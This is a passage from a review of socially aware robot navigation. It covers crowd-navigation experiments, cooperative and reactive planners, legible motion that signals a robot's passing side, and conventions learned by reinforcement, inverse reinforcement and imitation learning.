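The noncooperative planner, which predicted each person's movements separately, was therefore unsafe more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. More of its runs were in dense crowds, which explains part of the difference. The counts for each density level in Trautman's thesis imply that the ratio would have been between 2 and 2.5 if both planners had faced the same mix of crowds. That is still a large advantage for the cooperative planner, but it disappeared above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood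 almost shoulder to shoulder and both planners consistently failed.

The noncooperative planner rarely froze in the literal sense. It tended to creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. The reactive planner did stop. It made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, and in effect waited for the crowd to thin out. Its perfect safety record came from this caution, so it would have ranked first on safety alone.

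The best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities. The earlier conference paper, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes its performance as comparable to theirs up to nearly one person per square metre, while the 2015 paper puts the limit at about 0.8. The lower figure fits the safety results better. The noncooperative planner was also reasonably fast on the runs it finished, but in most of those, diners happened to leave an opening.

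The experiment has some weaknesses. Trautman developed the method and also decided when to stop the robot, and his presence nearby may have affected how people moved. The reactive planner could only drive forward, so its failure is weak evidence about reactive planners that can steer. The team also did not measure comfort, so it is unclear whether people made room willingly or because they felt they had to.

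One incident does show how people interpreted the robot's behavior. When its way was blocked, the cooperative robot kept turning on the spot as it searched for a new path. A diner noticed and moved around with it, always staying in front. The reactive robot stood still, and Trautman and colleagues note that people can't tell whether such a robot is waiting for them or switched off.

### Social forces and shared avoidance

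The idea that everyone gives way a little is older than the cafeteria study. Helbing and Molnár's social force model, published in 1995, describes a pedestrian as if forces were acting on them:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ + repulsion from other people and walls

The first term pulls the pedestrian back toward their preferred speed and direction, and τ is the time they take to adjust. The repulsion weakens with distance. If it accelerates two approaching walkers sideways, away from each other, at 0.4 metres per second squared for one second, each moves 20 centimetres aside and the gap between them widens by 40 centimetres. The pedestrians in the model do not plan. Trautman's closeness factor draws on this model but applies the repulsion to whole future paths, not only present positions.

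ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) explicitly divides the work of avoiding a collision between the two agents involved. Van den Berg and colleagues developed it for groups of robots or simulated agents that all follow the same rule. For each neighbour, an agent works out which relative velocities would cause a collision within the next few seconds and finds the smallest change that would prevent it. The agent takes responsibility for half of that change and relies on the neighbour for the other half. After doing this for every neighbour, it chooses the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

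For example, two robots may need to change their relative sideways velocity by 40 centimetres a second, so each changes its own by 20. If a person looking at a phone replaces one of the robots, the other still makes only half the correction. At the next update it makes half of the remaining correction, so it gets clear of the person later and with less room.

Trautman tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a predecessor of ORCA, in the cafeteria. If every robot runs this method, it guarantees that none of them collide or get caught in a reciprocal dance. But his robot sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight at it. He attributes this to noisy tracking and to the method's assumption that people choose their velocities by the same rule, and acknowledges that a better implementation might work.

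Researchers also use these models to simulate pedestrians, which can hide an assertive robot's faults. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an experiment in which an agent that ignored everyone was safer in an ORCA crowd than agents that used ORCA. The simulated people gave way so readily that the agent had no need to avoid them. A robot trained in such a crowd could easily learn to push through.

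### Whether better prediction helps

Neural networks can now forecast pedestrians' paths, including how pedestrians react to one another. Poddar and colleagues tested whether these forecasts help a robot move among people. They gave the same controller either constant-velocity prediction, which assumes people keep walking in a straight line at the same speed, or Social GAN, a network that generates possible paths for everyone together. The robot crossed a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres under three conditions: three people walked normally, one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, or one person suddenly turned back.

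With 20 sampled futures, Social GAN predicted better in every condition. Its average error was 26 centimetres against 39 when people walked normally, 28 against 33 when they ignored the robot, and 35 against 46 when they turned back. But neither the robot's closest distance to people nor its time to the goal improved significantly.

With only 20 trials per method in the first condition and 10 in each of the others, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The difference in accuracy may also be less useful than it looks. In their plots for recorded and simulated crowds, Poddar and colleagues score the network by the sample closest to the truth. If they did the same in the laboratory, the robot could not have used all of that accuracy, because it could not know which sample would be closest. With a single sample, the network was worse than constant velocity in two of the three conditions.

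They suggest two other explanations. Prediction errors still often approached one metre, which is a lot in such a small space. The network also predicted the robot's own path, and when the controller chose a different one, the forecast of how people would respond no longer applied. Participants did say informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with Social GAN, a difference that neither measure would capture.

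Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a larger experiment in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They analysed data from 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Pairs of people built towers of blocks at tables around a space 3.5 metres square while a robot travelled between the tables. The robot used five approaches in turn: ignoring people, assuming they would stand still, assuming they would move at a constant velocity, predicting their motion with a neural network, and using CoHAN, a planner that expects people to help avoid collisions.

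When prediction error was lower, the people and the team as a whole got slightly less done. Ratings of discomfort and workload showed no clear relationship with prediction error. Stratton and colleagues argue that average error doesn't show which mistakes matter. A forecast that puts someone half a metre too far back may lead the robot to calculate that it has time to cross in front of them, while an error of the same size in another direction may be harmless.

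The robot that ignored people reached more goals than the others, and the team was more productive with it than with the network or CoHAN. Some participants found it predictable, although they reported more discomfort with it than with the network. It moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, so people could work around it. A measure of efficiency can therefore favour a robot that leaves all the avoiding to others.

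Stratton and colleagues also measured responsibility, a score that is positive when someone moves to prevent a coming collision and negative when they move toward one. The robot averaged 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, while people averaged −0.04 and 0.02. People therefore did much less than the robot to avoid collisions, and in Michigan they moved slightly toward them on average. This probably hurt CoHAN, which expects people and the robot to share the work of avoiding collisions equally.

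These results support Trautman's claim that more accurate forecasts of individuals won't solve the problem. They offer less support for his remedy, because models that included cooperation did not reliably beat simple ones either. Differences between the settings may explain this. Diners could give way without failing at a task, while the participants in Michigan and Toulouse had to reach particular tables. Both newer experiments also penalized closeness instead of setting a strict limit, which makes freezing less likely. Cooperation is therefore most likely to matter in dense crowds where people are free to step aside, and engineers can't assume it elsewhere.

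### Robots that assume people will yield

A planner can be too cautious or too aggressive. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) traces both failures to modelling people and the robot independently. The planner's estimate of how likely someone is to give way can also cause either failure.

Suppose waiting for a person to pass delays the robot by 5 seconds. Going ahead causes no delay if the person yields, but leads to a near-collision if they don't, which the engineer treats as equivalent to a 50-second delay. If p is the probability that the person yields, going ahead has an expected penalty of 50 × (1 − p) seconds, so it is better than waiting only when p is above 0.9. A planner with p set to 0 always waits, so it never moves in a steady stream of people. With p set to 1, it always goes ahead, and if people actually yield 70% of the time, it causes a near-collision in three encounters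 out of ten.

Tests of robot navigation should count both collisions and completed tasks. A test that counts only collisions favours a robot that waits, as the reactive planner did in the cafeteria, while counting only completed tasks favours one that pushes through the crowd. Tests of language-model agents should likewise count both norm violations and completed tasks, because an agent can fail at its task by complying with a norm.

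The probability of yielding also depends on the robot. The Toulouse experiment used a 227-kilogram PR2, while the Michigan one used a Stretch weighing about 25 kilograms. People in Toulouse took more responsibility for avoiding the robot and often yielded to it, whereas those in Michigan tended to ignore the small robot and reach around it. Stratton and colleagues suspect that size was part of the reason, but they can't separate its effect from other differences between the sites. If they are right, data collected with a heavy robot will show most people giving way, partly because they are wary of it. A planner fitted to that data would estimate a high p and move more assertively.

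## Motion that shows the robot's intention: from reaching for objects to passing in a hallway

The diners in the cafeteria could make room for the robot more easily if they could tell where it was about to go. A robot can help by choosing movements that reveal its plan early, even if they take slightly longer than a more direct path. The theory of such movements comes from research on robot arms, where the person nearby mostly watches. In a hallway the person is walking too, so researchers had to reconsider which part of its plan the robot should show.

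### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictable motion, which matches what people expect, is different from legible motion, which makes the robot's intentions clear, and that the two properties can conflict. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible.

The argument rests on two inferences that people make about one another, which *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates with the example of making coffee. Someone who sees a colleague pouring beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee. Someone who already knows that the colleague wants coffee expects them to pour beans into the grinder. Legible motion makes the goal easy to infer from the action, while predictable motion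 matches the action that people expect when they know the goal.

Handwriting shows the same difference. People make some effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result. In a diary they write in their usual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened it would expect.

Suppose a robot reaches for one of two objects side by side. Anyone who knows the target expects the hand to go straight to it. But for much of the way, a straight reach brings the hand closer to both objects, so an onlooker who doesn't know the target can't be sure which one the robot is reaching for. If the hand bends outward, away from the wrong object, the onlooker can tell sooner, although nobody would have expected that path.

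Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, expresses this exactly:

P(goal | motion) ∝ P(motion | goal) × P(goal)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is how likely each goal seemed before the robot moved. Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the movement for someone who knows the goal. Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion), the probability of the true goal for someone who has seen the movement. Goyal and colleagues point out that the same movement maximises both if no other goal could explain it. The two conflict when an efficient start toward the true goal would also be a sensible start toward another one.

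### A formula for the observer

To plan legible motion, a robot needs an estimate of what the observer believes. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficiency. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. The observer therefore finds a slightly roundabout path a little surprising but doesn't rule it out. For hallways, Goyal and colleagues write the observer's belief that the robot has intention g as

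P(g | motion) = exp(−C(g)/λ) / [sum of exp(−C(g′)/λ) over all possible intentions g′]

Here C(g) is the cost of the observed motion if the robot intends g, and λ stands for the observer's inattention.

Suppose two intentions have costs 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the exponentials are 0.37 and 0.14, and the observer's belief in the lower-cost intention is 0.73. At λ = 5, the exponentials are 0.82 and 0.67, and the belief falls to 0.55. As λ grows without limit, the belief approaches an even split, as it would in someone too distracted to draw any conclusion. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the lower-cost intention.

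With two possible intentions, the observer's belief depends only on the difference in cost divided by λ. To bring the distracted observer from 0.55 back to 0.73, the robot would need a cost difference of 5 instead of 1, which means a much more pronounced movement. But the formula is a crude model of distraction because it treats every part of the movement as equally harder to read. A person who looks up from a phone has missed the beginning, which is when legible motion conveys most of its information.

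The same formula shows how legibility and predictability can conflict. Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts on the midline between them, 60 centimetres away. The robot wants the right-hand cup. The cost is the length of the path, and λ is 5 centimetres. When the hand has covered half the distance forward, the observer compares the remaining distance to each cup. On the direct path, 30.4 centimetres remain to the right-hand cup and 33.5 to the left-hand one, a difference of only 3.1 centimetres. If the hand has swung 20 centimetres to the right of the midline, the difference is 10.8 centimetres.

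| Position of the hand at halfway | Length of the whole path | Belief in the right-hand cup at halfway | Probability of the path, relative to the direct one, if the observer knows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm right of the midline (direct) | 61 cm | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 cm right | 68 cm | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 60 cm right | 125 cm | 0.97 | 0.000002 |

The moderate swing adds 7 centimetres to the robot's path and makes the observer much more certain. The enormous swing scores even higher because the formula includes only two possible goals. A real onlooker would probably wonder whether the hand was reaching for something else or the robot was broken.

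### What people saw when they watched

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory on novices with three characters: a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. In the 2013 experiments, participants watched the first part of a recorded reach, predicted its goal and rated their confidence. A motion counted as more legible if participants predicted its goal correctly sooner and with more confidence. The results supported the theory's main claim that legibility and predictability can contradict each other, in people's judgements as well as in the equations.

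A companion paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), describes a program that reshapes paths to raise the observer's belief in the true goal. The program limits how unexpected the path can become, using what the paper calls a trust region. Within the limit, the reshaped paths were significantly more legible to participants. Beyond it, the motion confused people, and their confidence that they knew the robot's goal fell significantly. A designer can therefore reasonably aim for the middle row of the table but not the bottom row, even though the bottom row scores higher under the formula.

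*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also warns against exaggeration and recommends repeated studies with people. Repetition could matter because expectations change. Someone who has seen the same robot bend its reach fifty times may come to expect the bend and be surprised by a direct reach. Ratings from a first encounter can't show whether this happens.

Participants in the watching experiments also had an easy task. They could attend to the robot from the start of its movement, had nothing else to do, and didn't have to keep out of its way.

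### From destinations to passing sides

Many researchers who applied legibility to mobile robots kept the idea that the robot should reveal its destination. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) designed a planner for a restaurant robot that brings an item to one customer while others look on. The planner first computes the path an ordinary robot would take to each customer. It then favours a path that heads in much the same direction as the route to the intended customer and in a different direction from the routes to the others. It ignores any stretch of the path outside the customer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and adds a penalty to keep the robot where the customer can see it.

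This suits a restaurant, where a customer wants to know whether the plate is theirs. But a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway already knows that it is heading for the end of the hallway behind them, and that doesn't tell them whether to step left or right.

*Social Momentum* (2018), by Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, describes a robot that signals how it intends to avoid people. The planner uses each person's past motion to estimate the side on which they are likely to pass, then chooses a movement that reinforces this expectation. If a person has drifted slightly to one side, the robot moves clearly to the other.

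The method uses angular momentum, a measure of rotation, to track the side on which two walkers are starting to pass each other. It is proportional to their relative speed multiplied by the distance by which they would miss each other if neither changed course. Its sign shows the side on which they would pass. If a robot and a person approach each other at 1.4 metres a second and would miss by 10 centimetres, the product is 0.14. At 60 centimetres it is 0.84, and the passing side is much more obvious. On an exact collision course it is zero, because no side has emerged yet. The planner rewards movements that increase its size without changing its sign, so the robot exaggerates a choice that is already under way.

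In simulations, the paths of agents using Social Momentum tangled around one another less than those of agents using common collision-avoidance methods. A user study then gave some evidence that observers can more easily work out what is happening when paths are less tangled. This support is indirect because the study's participants looked at the paths rather than walking along them.

Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, extended the definitions to cover such cases by letting the goal be a region that changes during an encounter, so that a passing side can count as a goal. On their account, legibility lets the other person quickly infer how the robot plans to avoid them, and predictability lets them carry out the rest of the encounter with confidence.

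### Five controllers in one hallway

In September 2026, Goyal and colleagues reported a direct comparison between robot motion that shows the robot's destination and motion that shows which side it will pass on. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers and asked 45 people to play factory inspectors. Participants walked back and forth to place six coloured stickers on pads at the two ends, and a robot met them head-on each time. A gong signalled when participants should set off, to keep the encounters alike.

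Each person did this five times, for about 80 seconds, with a different controller each time. All five controllers used the same planning method, which compared 250 possible movements over the next three seconds and updated the plan 20 times a second. They differed in what the robot tried to show:

- No signal: the planner considered only progress and avoiding collisions.
- Destination: it earned an extra reward for making clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
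- Fixed side: it earned the reward for making clear on which side the robot would pass. The experimenters assigned the side at random, and the robot kept to it throughout the encounter.
- Adaptive side: it worked in the same way, but switched to the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- Social Momentum: it reinforced whichever passing side was emerging.

The destination, fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers gave the most weight to the earliest part of the planned movement so the robot would show its intention promptly.

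Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. Goyal and colleagues also calculated two measures from the recorded movements. Conflict-resolution time is how long before their closest approach the participant and robot got on course, and stayed on course, to pass at a comfortable distance, which the researchers set at 80 centimetres between centres. The robot's share of avoidance is the fraction of the total reduction in collision risk that came from the robot's changes of speed and direction.

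| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

Participants rated Social Momentum and the adaptive side as more competent than the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. The adaptive side caused less discomfort than the fixed side or the destination controller, and no other differences in discomfort were reliable. Participants also thought a collision was less likely with Social Momentum than with no signal.

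People walked at about 1.1 metres a second and the robot at no more than 0.33, so they approached each other at roughly 1.4 metres a second. At that speed, the times imply that with Social Momentum, the person and the robot had resolved the encounter while they were still more than two metres apart. With the destination controller, they resolved it about 10 centimetres before they drew level.

Showing the destination was therefore no better than showing nothing, and the robot's share of avoidance was reliably lower. This is probably because the most direct path to the end of a hallway is also the clearest sign of going there. The extra reward kept the robot on a narrow line toward the end, where the person was also walking. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and that they felt "about to bump into the robot each time".

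People also walked more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on. Their average acceleration, which reflects how abruptly they had to change their movement, was lower with all three passing-side controllers than with no signal or the destination controller. The robot caused more mental effort and frustration when it gave no signal than when it used the adaptive-side controller. Unnecessary turning in people's paths didn't differ reliably between any of the controllers.

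Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly and accurately tell "where the robot wants to go", and the answers did not differ reliably between controllers. This result complicates an interpretation based on legibility, but the question may have been the wrong one. Everyone knew where the robot was going in a hallway with two ends, and the passing-side controllers were meant to show which side it would pass on. After seeing this result, Goyal and colleagues chose conflict-resolution time and the robot's share of avoidance as substitute measures. The analysis of both is therefore exploratory and provides weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

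The substitute measures also describe how the robot and the person move, not what the person believes. A robot that moves aside early creates a comfortable gap whether or not the person has inferred anything from the movement. If the two pass less than 80 centimetres apart, no earlier moment can meet the definition of a resolved conflict, so the measure does not separate early passing from wide passing. This is less of a worry because the ranking of the controllers stayed stable for thresholds between 60 centimetres and a metre.

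Even with Social Momentum, the best controller, the robot contributed 23% of the avoidance and the participants contributed the rest.

### Early signals and customary sides

Goyal and colleagues checked whether the controllers that showed a side succeeded simply because they kept to the side that people customarily take. There was clearly a convention, since pairs passed on the same side in 69% of all encounters. But results were worst with the two controllers under which pairs followed it most often. Pairs passed on the customary side in 81% of encounters with the destination controller and 76% with the no-signal controller. Neither controller showed a preference, so the person chose the side.

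The fixed-side controller followed the convention in only 51% of encounters, about the rate expected if people accepted whichever side the robot picked at random. People and the robot still resolved conflicts earlier than with the destination controller or with no signal, and people walked more smoothly. An early signal therefore seems to help coordination even when it points to the unusual side.

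Participants rated the robot no more competent when it kept to a fixed side than when it gave no signal, and one remarked that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". They gave better ratings to the controllers that responded to the person. In the Toyota hallway, the robot moved both early and to the customary side, so that experiment could not separate the effects of timing and side. A robot that had learned the local side from recordings of pedestrians would still have to show its choice in time.

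Goyal and colleagues concede that they could not fully separate the effect of signalling from that of making room. When the robot moves to one side, it shows the person which side it will take and also clears part of their path. A cleaner test would keep the robot's path the same and announce the side another way, such as with a light. If people then resolved the encounter just as early, the early resolution could be attributed to the information.

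### Distracted pedestrians

Participants in the first study had little to think about except stickers and the robot. For a second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited 45 new participants, who listened to spoken passages through earbuds and answered comprehension questions on a phone as they walked. These participants encountered only three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no signal. The undistracted participants from the first study served as the comparison group.

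The distracted participants reported about twice as much mental demand as the first group (8.58 against 4.14 on the 21-point scale) and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres a second instead of 1.11. Even so, 91% of them answered every question in the listening task correctly. The robot had to change its movement more abruptly around them.

| Controller, with distracted participants | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
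|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 2.35 s | 0.24 |
| Adaptive side | 1.78 s | 0.23 |
| No signal | 0.81 s | 0.20 |

All the differences in time were reliable. Both controllers that signalled a side did a larger share of the avoiding than the one that did not. People also walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal. They tended to walk more smoothly with the adaptive side too, but that difference was not reliable.

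Distracted participants did not rate any controller reliably higher than another for competence, comfort or anything else. Someone relying only on the questionnaires would have concluded that legible motion made no difference to these participants, even though it changed how the encounters went.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to the robot's motion at the edge of their attention, without forming an opinion of it. Their ratings varied less than the first group's, as if they had judged every robot fine. A simpler possible explanation is that a robot that gets out of the way makes the encounter easier whether or not the person notices, and people don't give the robot credit for what they didn't notice. The measurements fit both explanations, because neither study tracked where people looked or had them report, during an encounter, which side they expected the robot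 to take.

A direct test found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller on any measure. The results therefore don't show that distraction removed the advantage in ratings, even though that advantage was reliable in only one of the two studies. The same test counts against Goyal and colleagues' prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. Faster walkers showed a hint of such an effect. At the upper quartile of walking speed, Social Momentum lowered people's acceleration by 0.25 metres per second squared when they were distracted and by 0.17 when they were not, but the overall test for a combined effect of controller, speed and distraction was not significant.

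The robot used the same λ for distracted people as for attentive ones, so the study does not show whether more exaggerated motion would have helped the distracted group. Goyal and colleagues plan to have a robot estimate inattention as it moves and adapt to it. The trust-region experiments suggest a limit to such adaptation, since motion exaggerated enough for someone on the phone could confuse everyone else in the hallway.

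Both studies took place under easy conditions. The robot moved at a third of normal walking speed or less, so participants had plenty of time to react and little to fear from a collision. The participants came from a university, were in their early twenties on average and knew more about robots than most people do. They also met the robot one at a time. In a group, a movement that signals the left side to one person may look like the right side to another. The engineers tuned each controller separately, which is sensible in practice, but some of the differences between the controllers' results may come from the tuning.

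### Motion compared with words and lights

A robot can also announce its intention outright. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Online, 210 people each watched ten short videos and were asked what the robot would do next. In each video, the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm, switched on lights, displayed text such as "TURNING LEFT", spoke the same words, or gave no signal.

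Without a signal, people chose the right answer 14% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six answers. Body motion raised accuracy to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Adding a second, matching signal to speech, text or lights did not improve accuracy.

People's confidence did not rise with their accuracy. Those who saw no signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7, although they were nearly always wrong. Body motion tripled accuracy, but confidence dropped slightly, to 4.2. Body motion therefore met only half of the definition of legibility, which requires an inference to be both confident and correct. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the signals. As with the distracted walkers, the benefit appeared in people's behavior but not in their questionnaire answers.

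The comparison probably overstates how well text and speech work. The display was large and easy to see in the videos, and the words stated the answer to the question. In a real corridor, the robot may be facing the wrong way, the room may be noisy or the pedestrian may not know the language. Cohen and colleagues also did not optimise the body movements for legibility, as Dragan and Srinivasa had done with reaching, so 44% is not an upper limit for motion.

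## Conventions learned from data compared with conventions written by hand

The pedestrians in Goyal and colleagues' hallway customarily passed on one side, and in the Toyota hallway engineers wrote a passing side into the robot's planner. A robot can also learn which side to use by trial and error in simulation, by inferring preferences from recordings of people walking, or by imitating a person steering with a joystick. These learning methods replace some hand-written rules with data, but engineers still decide what the robot measures and what counts as success.

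### Learning to keep right by trial and error

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to keep right when it meets people and to overtake them on the left. They argued that it is hard to specify how people give way, because this varies from person to person and even between one person's repeated walks, but much easier to specify what counts as a violation.

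The system describes each situation with a short list of numbers. For the robot, these are its distance from the goal, preferred speed, current velocity, heading and radius. For each nearby person, they are the position, velocity, heading and radius, all of which sensors can measure. The list leaves out each person's destination and preferred walking speed because the robot can't observe them.

The basic reward is positive when the robot reaches its goal and negative when it collides with someone or comes within 20 centimetres of them. A neural network estimates the value of each situation, which is higher the sooner the robot is likely to arrive. The robot then compares possible velocities and chooses the one with the highest

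reward now + discount × value of the situation that follows

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Roboticists call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

To produce the keep-right convention, Chen and colleagues added a fixed penalty that applies when the nearest person is in one of three zones:

- Meeting: an oncoming person is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the robot's right.
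- Overtaking: a slower person walking the same way is up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the robot's left.
- Crossing: a person within 2 metres is crossing from the left, and their motion relative to the robot's points to the wrong side.

The size of the penalty determines how much delay the robot accepts to follow the convention, much as λ does in a cost function. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and loses 10% of its value with each second of delay. Arriving after 5 seconds is then worth 0.59, and after 6 seconds 0.53. If keeping right takes one extra second, the robot will do so only to avoid penalties of more than 0.06.

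Training used only simulated, random encounters among two to four agents that all followed the same policy. In at least 90% of these encounters, an agent could travel almost straight to its goal, so the program stored collisions separately so that the network kept learning from them. It also mirrored some of the paths to include examples of passing on both sides. Without the mirroring, a policy could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 training episodes. A full run of 3,000 episodes took about nine hours.

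The zones did not have to be exact. Making them 30% smaller increased the learning time from 700 to 1,250 episodes but had little effect on the final behaviour. However, zones that were too large could prevent training from converging.

### How much of the norm came from the reward

Chen and colleagues also trained a policy without the zones and one with mirrored zones, for places where people keep left. They tested all three in 200 random encounters. The table shows the share of two-agent encounters that followed the right-handed rules.

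| Penalty used in training | Meeting: keep right | Crossing | Overtaking: pass on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Left-handed zones | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| Right-handed zones | 98% | 85% | 83% |

Even without the zones, the agents developed a convention and kept right in 90% of meetings. Choosing sides consistently helps two agents, whichever side they choose. But the same policy usually overtook on the right, so it mixed right-handed and left-handed rules. In an earlier version of the system, agents of different sizes and speeds tended to pass on the left, while identical ones passed on the right. The side also depended on the network's random initialization and the particular encounters it trained on.

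The choice of side therefore came from the engineers, who could reverse it by mirroring the zones. The policy learned when and how far to turn, and when following the convention would take too long. This division of labour is useful because people can easily name a side but can't easily describe the manoeuvre. However, calling the result a learned norm hides how much of it Chen and colleagues wrote by hand.

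The scores are also not fully independent of training, because an agent counted as violating the rules if it spent more than half a second in a zone that training had penalised. The table shows that the penalties worked, but not that pedestrians would judge the encounters the same way. With four agents, where the rules can conflict, compliance with the right-handed rules fell to 88% in meetings, 71% in crossings and 70% in overtaking.

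Chen and colleagues tested the right-handed policy among pedestrians on a wheeled vehicle in a busy university building. The vehicle travelled at 1.2 metres a second, about walking pace, to ten random goals that were on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and these were students going to lectures and tourists rather than recruited participants. A safety driver walked about five metres behind and never had to intervene.

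Ten runs of that length would take at least seven minutes and include roughly 70 close encounters, which is good evidence that the system could work outside simulation. The runs are weaker evidence that the vehicle followed the norm, because Chen and colleagues write that it "generally respected social norms" but don't report how often it passed people on each side, compare it with another planner or provide ratings from the people it met. The vehicle also relied on a conventional planner to find a route around walls and furniture.

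### Inferring preferences from how people walk

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward or cost function from recorded behaviour. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it in 2016 to model how pedestrians avoid one another. Like Dragan and Srinivasa's model of an observer, theirs assumes that paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises:

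P(paths) ∝ exp(−(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₙfₙ))

Here "paths" means the paths of everyone in the encounter taken together. Each f is a measurable feature of those paths, and each θ is its learned weight. Most features are continuous: travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to other people and to obstacles. Others describe discrete choices, such as which side two people pass on and whether someone walks through a group.

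The program adjusts the weights until the paths that the model generates have the same average features as the recorded ones. If people pass on the right in 80 of 100 recorded encounters, and the two sides are otherwise equally good, the model should make passing on the right four times as likely as passing on the left. The program achieves this by adding a penalty of 1.39 to passing on the left, because exp(1.39) is about 4. It learns the customary side from the recordings, whereas Chen and colleagues had to specify it.

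But engineers still choose the features. If people in a building avoid walking between a speaker and an audience, and no feature describes this, the model can't learn it as a separate preference. Drawing random samples from the model also takes too long while the robot is moving, so the robot follows the single most likely set of paths instead of reproducing the mixture of behaviour it learned. In the example, it would pass on the right every time, although people do so only 80% of the time.

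The recordings were small by current standards. The first set was one hour of motion capture, in which four people walked between numbered positions in a test area of about 11 by 8 metres. They read and memorised newspaper articles at each position, which distracted them from how they were walking. The second set covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on encounters they had held back from training. It predicted people's paths more accurately than social forces or a reciprocal-avoidance method, even though they had fitted both to the same data.

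They then compared the method with a conventional planner in ten recorded hallway encounters, with each planner replacing one of the walkers. When the conventional planner had to stay 80 centimetres from people, it found no path in 60% of time steps. At 20 centimetres it rarely got stuck, but its closest approach to people averaged 16 centimetres. The learned method never got stuck, and its closest approach averaged 34 centimetres. This test was easy, like Trautman's with the Zurich video, because the recorded pedestrians had already made room for a person. Kretzschmar and colleagues also drove a robotic wheelchair past people in an office corridor, but they describe these encounters individually and give no overall success rate.

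### Imitating a person with a joystick

With imitation learning, designers don't have to specify a reward or its features. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, recorded four people driving a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal by joystick around the University of Texas at Austin. The 138 recordings cover 8.7 hours and 25 miles, including pavements, stairs, doorways and the crowds outside the football stadium on match days. Each recording is labelled with the social situations it contains. Moving with the flow of pedestrians appears in 74 recordings, but crossing a queue and blind corners appear in only six each. Researchers later used SCAND scenes to test vision-language models.

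Karnan and colleagues used behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. They trained a neural network to predict the human driver's path and joystick commands from two seconds of sensor readings. The network also receives the path and speeds proposed by move_base, a widely used conventional planner with no social rules, so it can correct that plan instead of producing one from scratch.

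On recordings held back from training, the network's paths deviated from the human driver's by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 1.25 metres for move_base. Fourteen people then met the Spot in two indoor scenarios, standing in its path in one and walking toward it in the other. On five-point scales, they rated the network 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, and move_base 2.86 and 2.89.

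This is a large difference, but both scenarios were simple encounters with one person. The deviation figures also favour the network, because it was trained to match the human driver's path. move_base was also a weak baseline for the ratings, because it does not distinguish people from furniture.

### How often an ordinary planner already matches people

A year later, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* how much learning adds. They replayed SCAND recordings to four conventional planners with default settings and gave each a goal 10 metres ahead on the human driver's path. Three of the planners had some social component, such as a bell-shaped penalty around people, and the fourth, move_base, had none.

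Raj and colleagues measured the largest gap between each plan and the human driver's path, and counted the plan as socially compliant if the gap was less than a metre. move_base did best, meeting this standard in about 80% of scenes. In roughly 5% of scenes, the conventional planners deviated by more than three metres. They examined 50 of these scenes and found that many required an understanding of what people were doing. In one, the robot had to approach a waiting line carefully and expect people to make room. In another, it had to let someone pass before moving forward.

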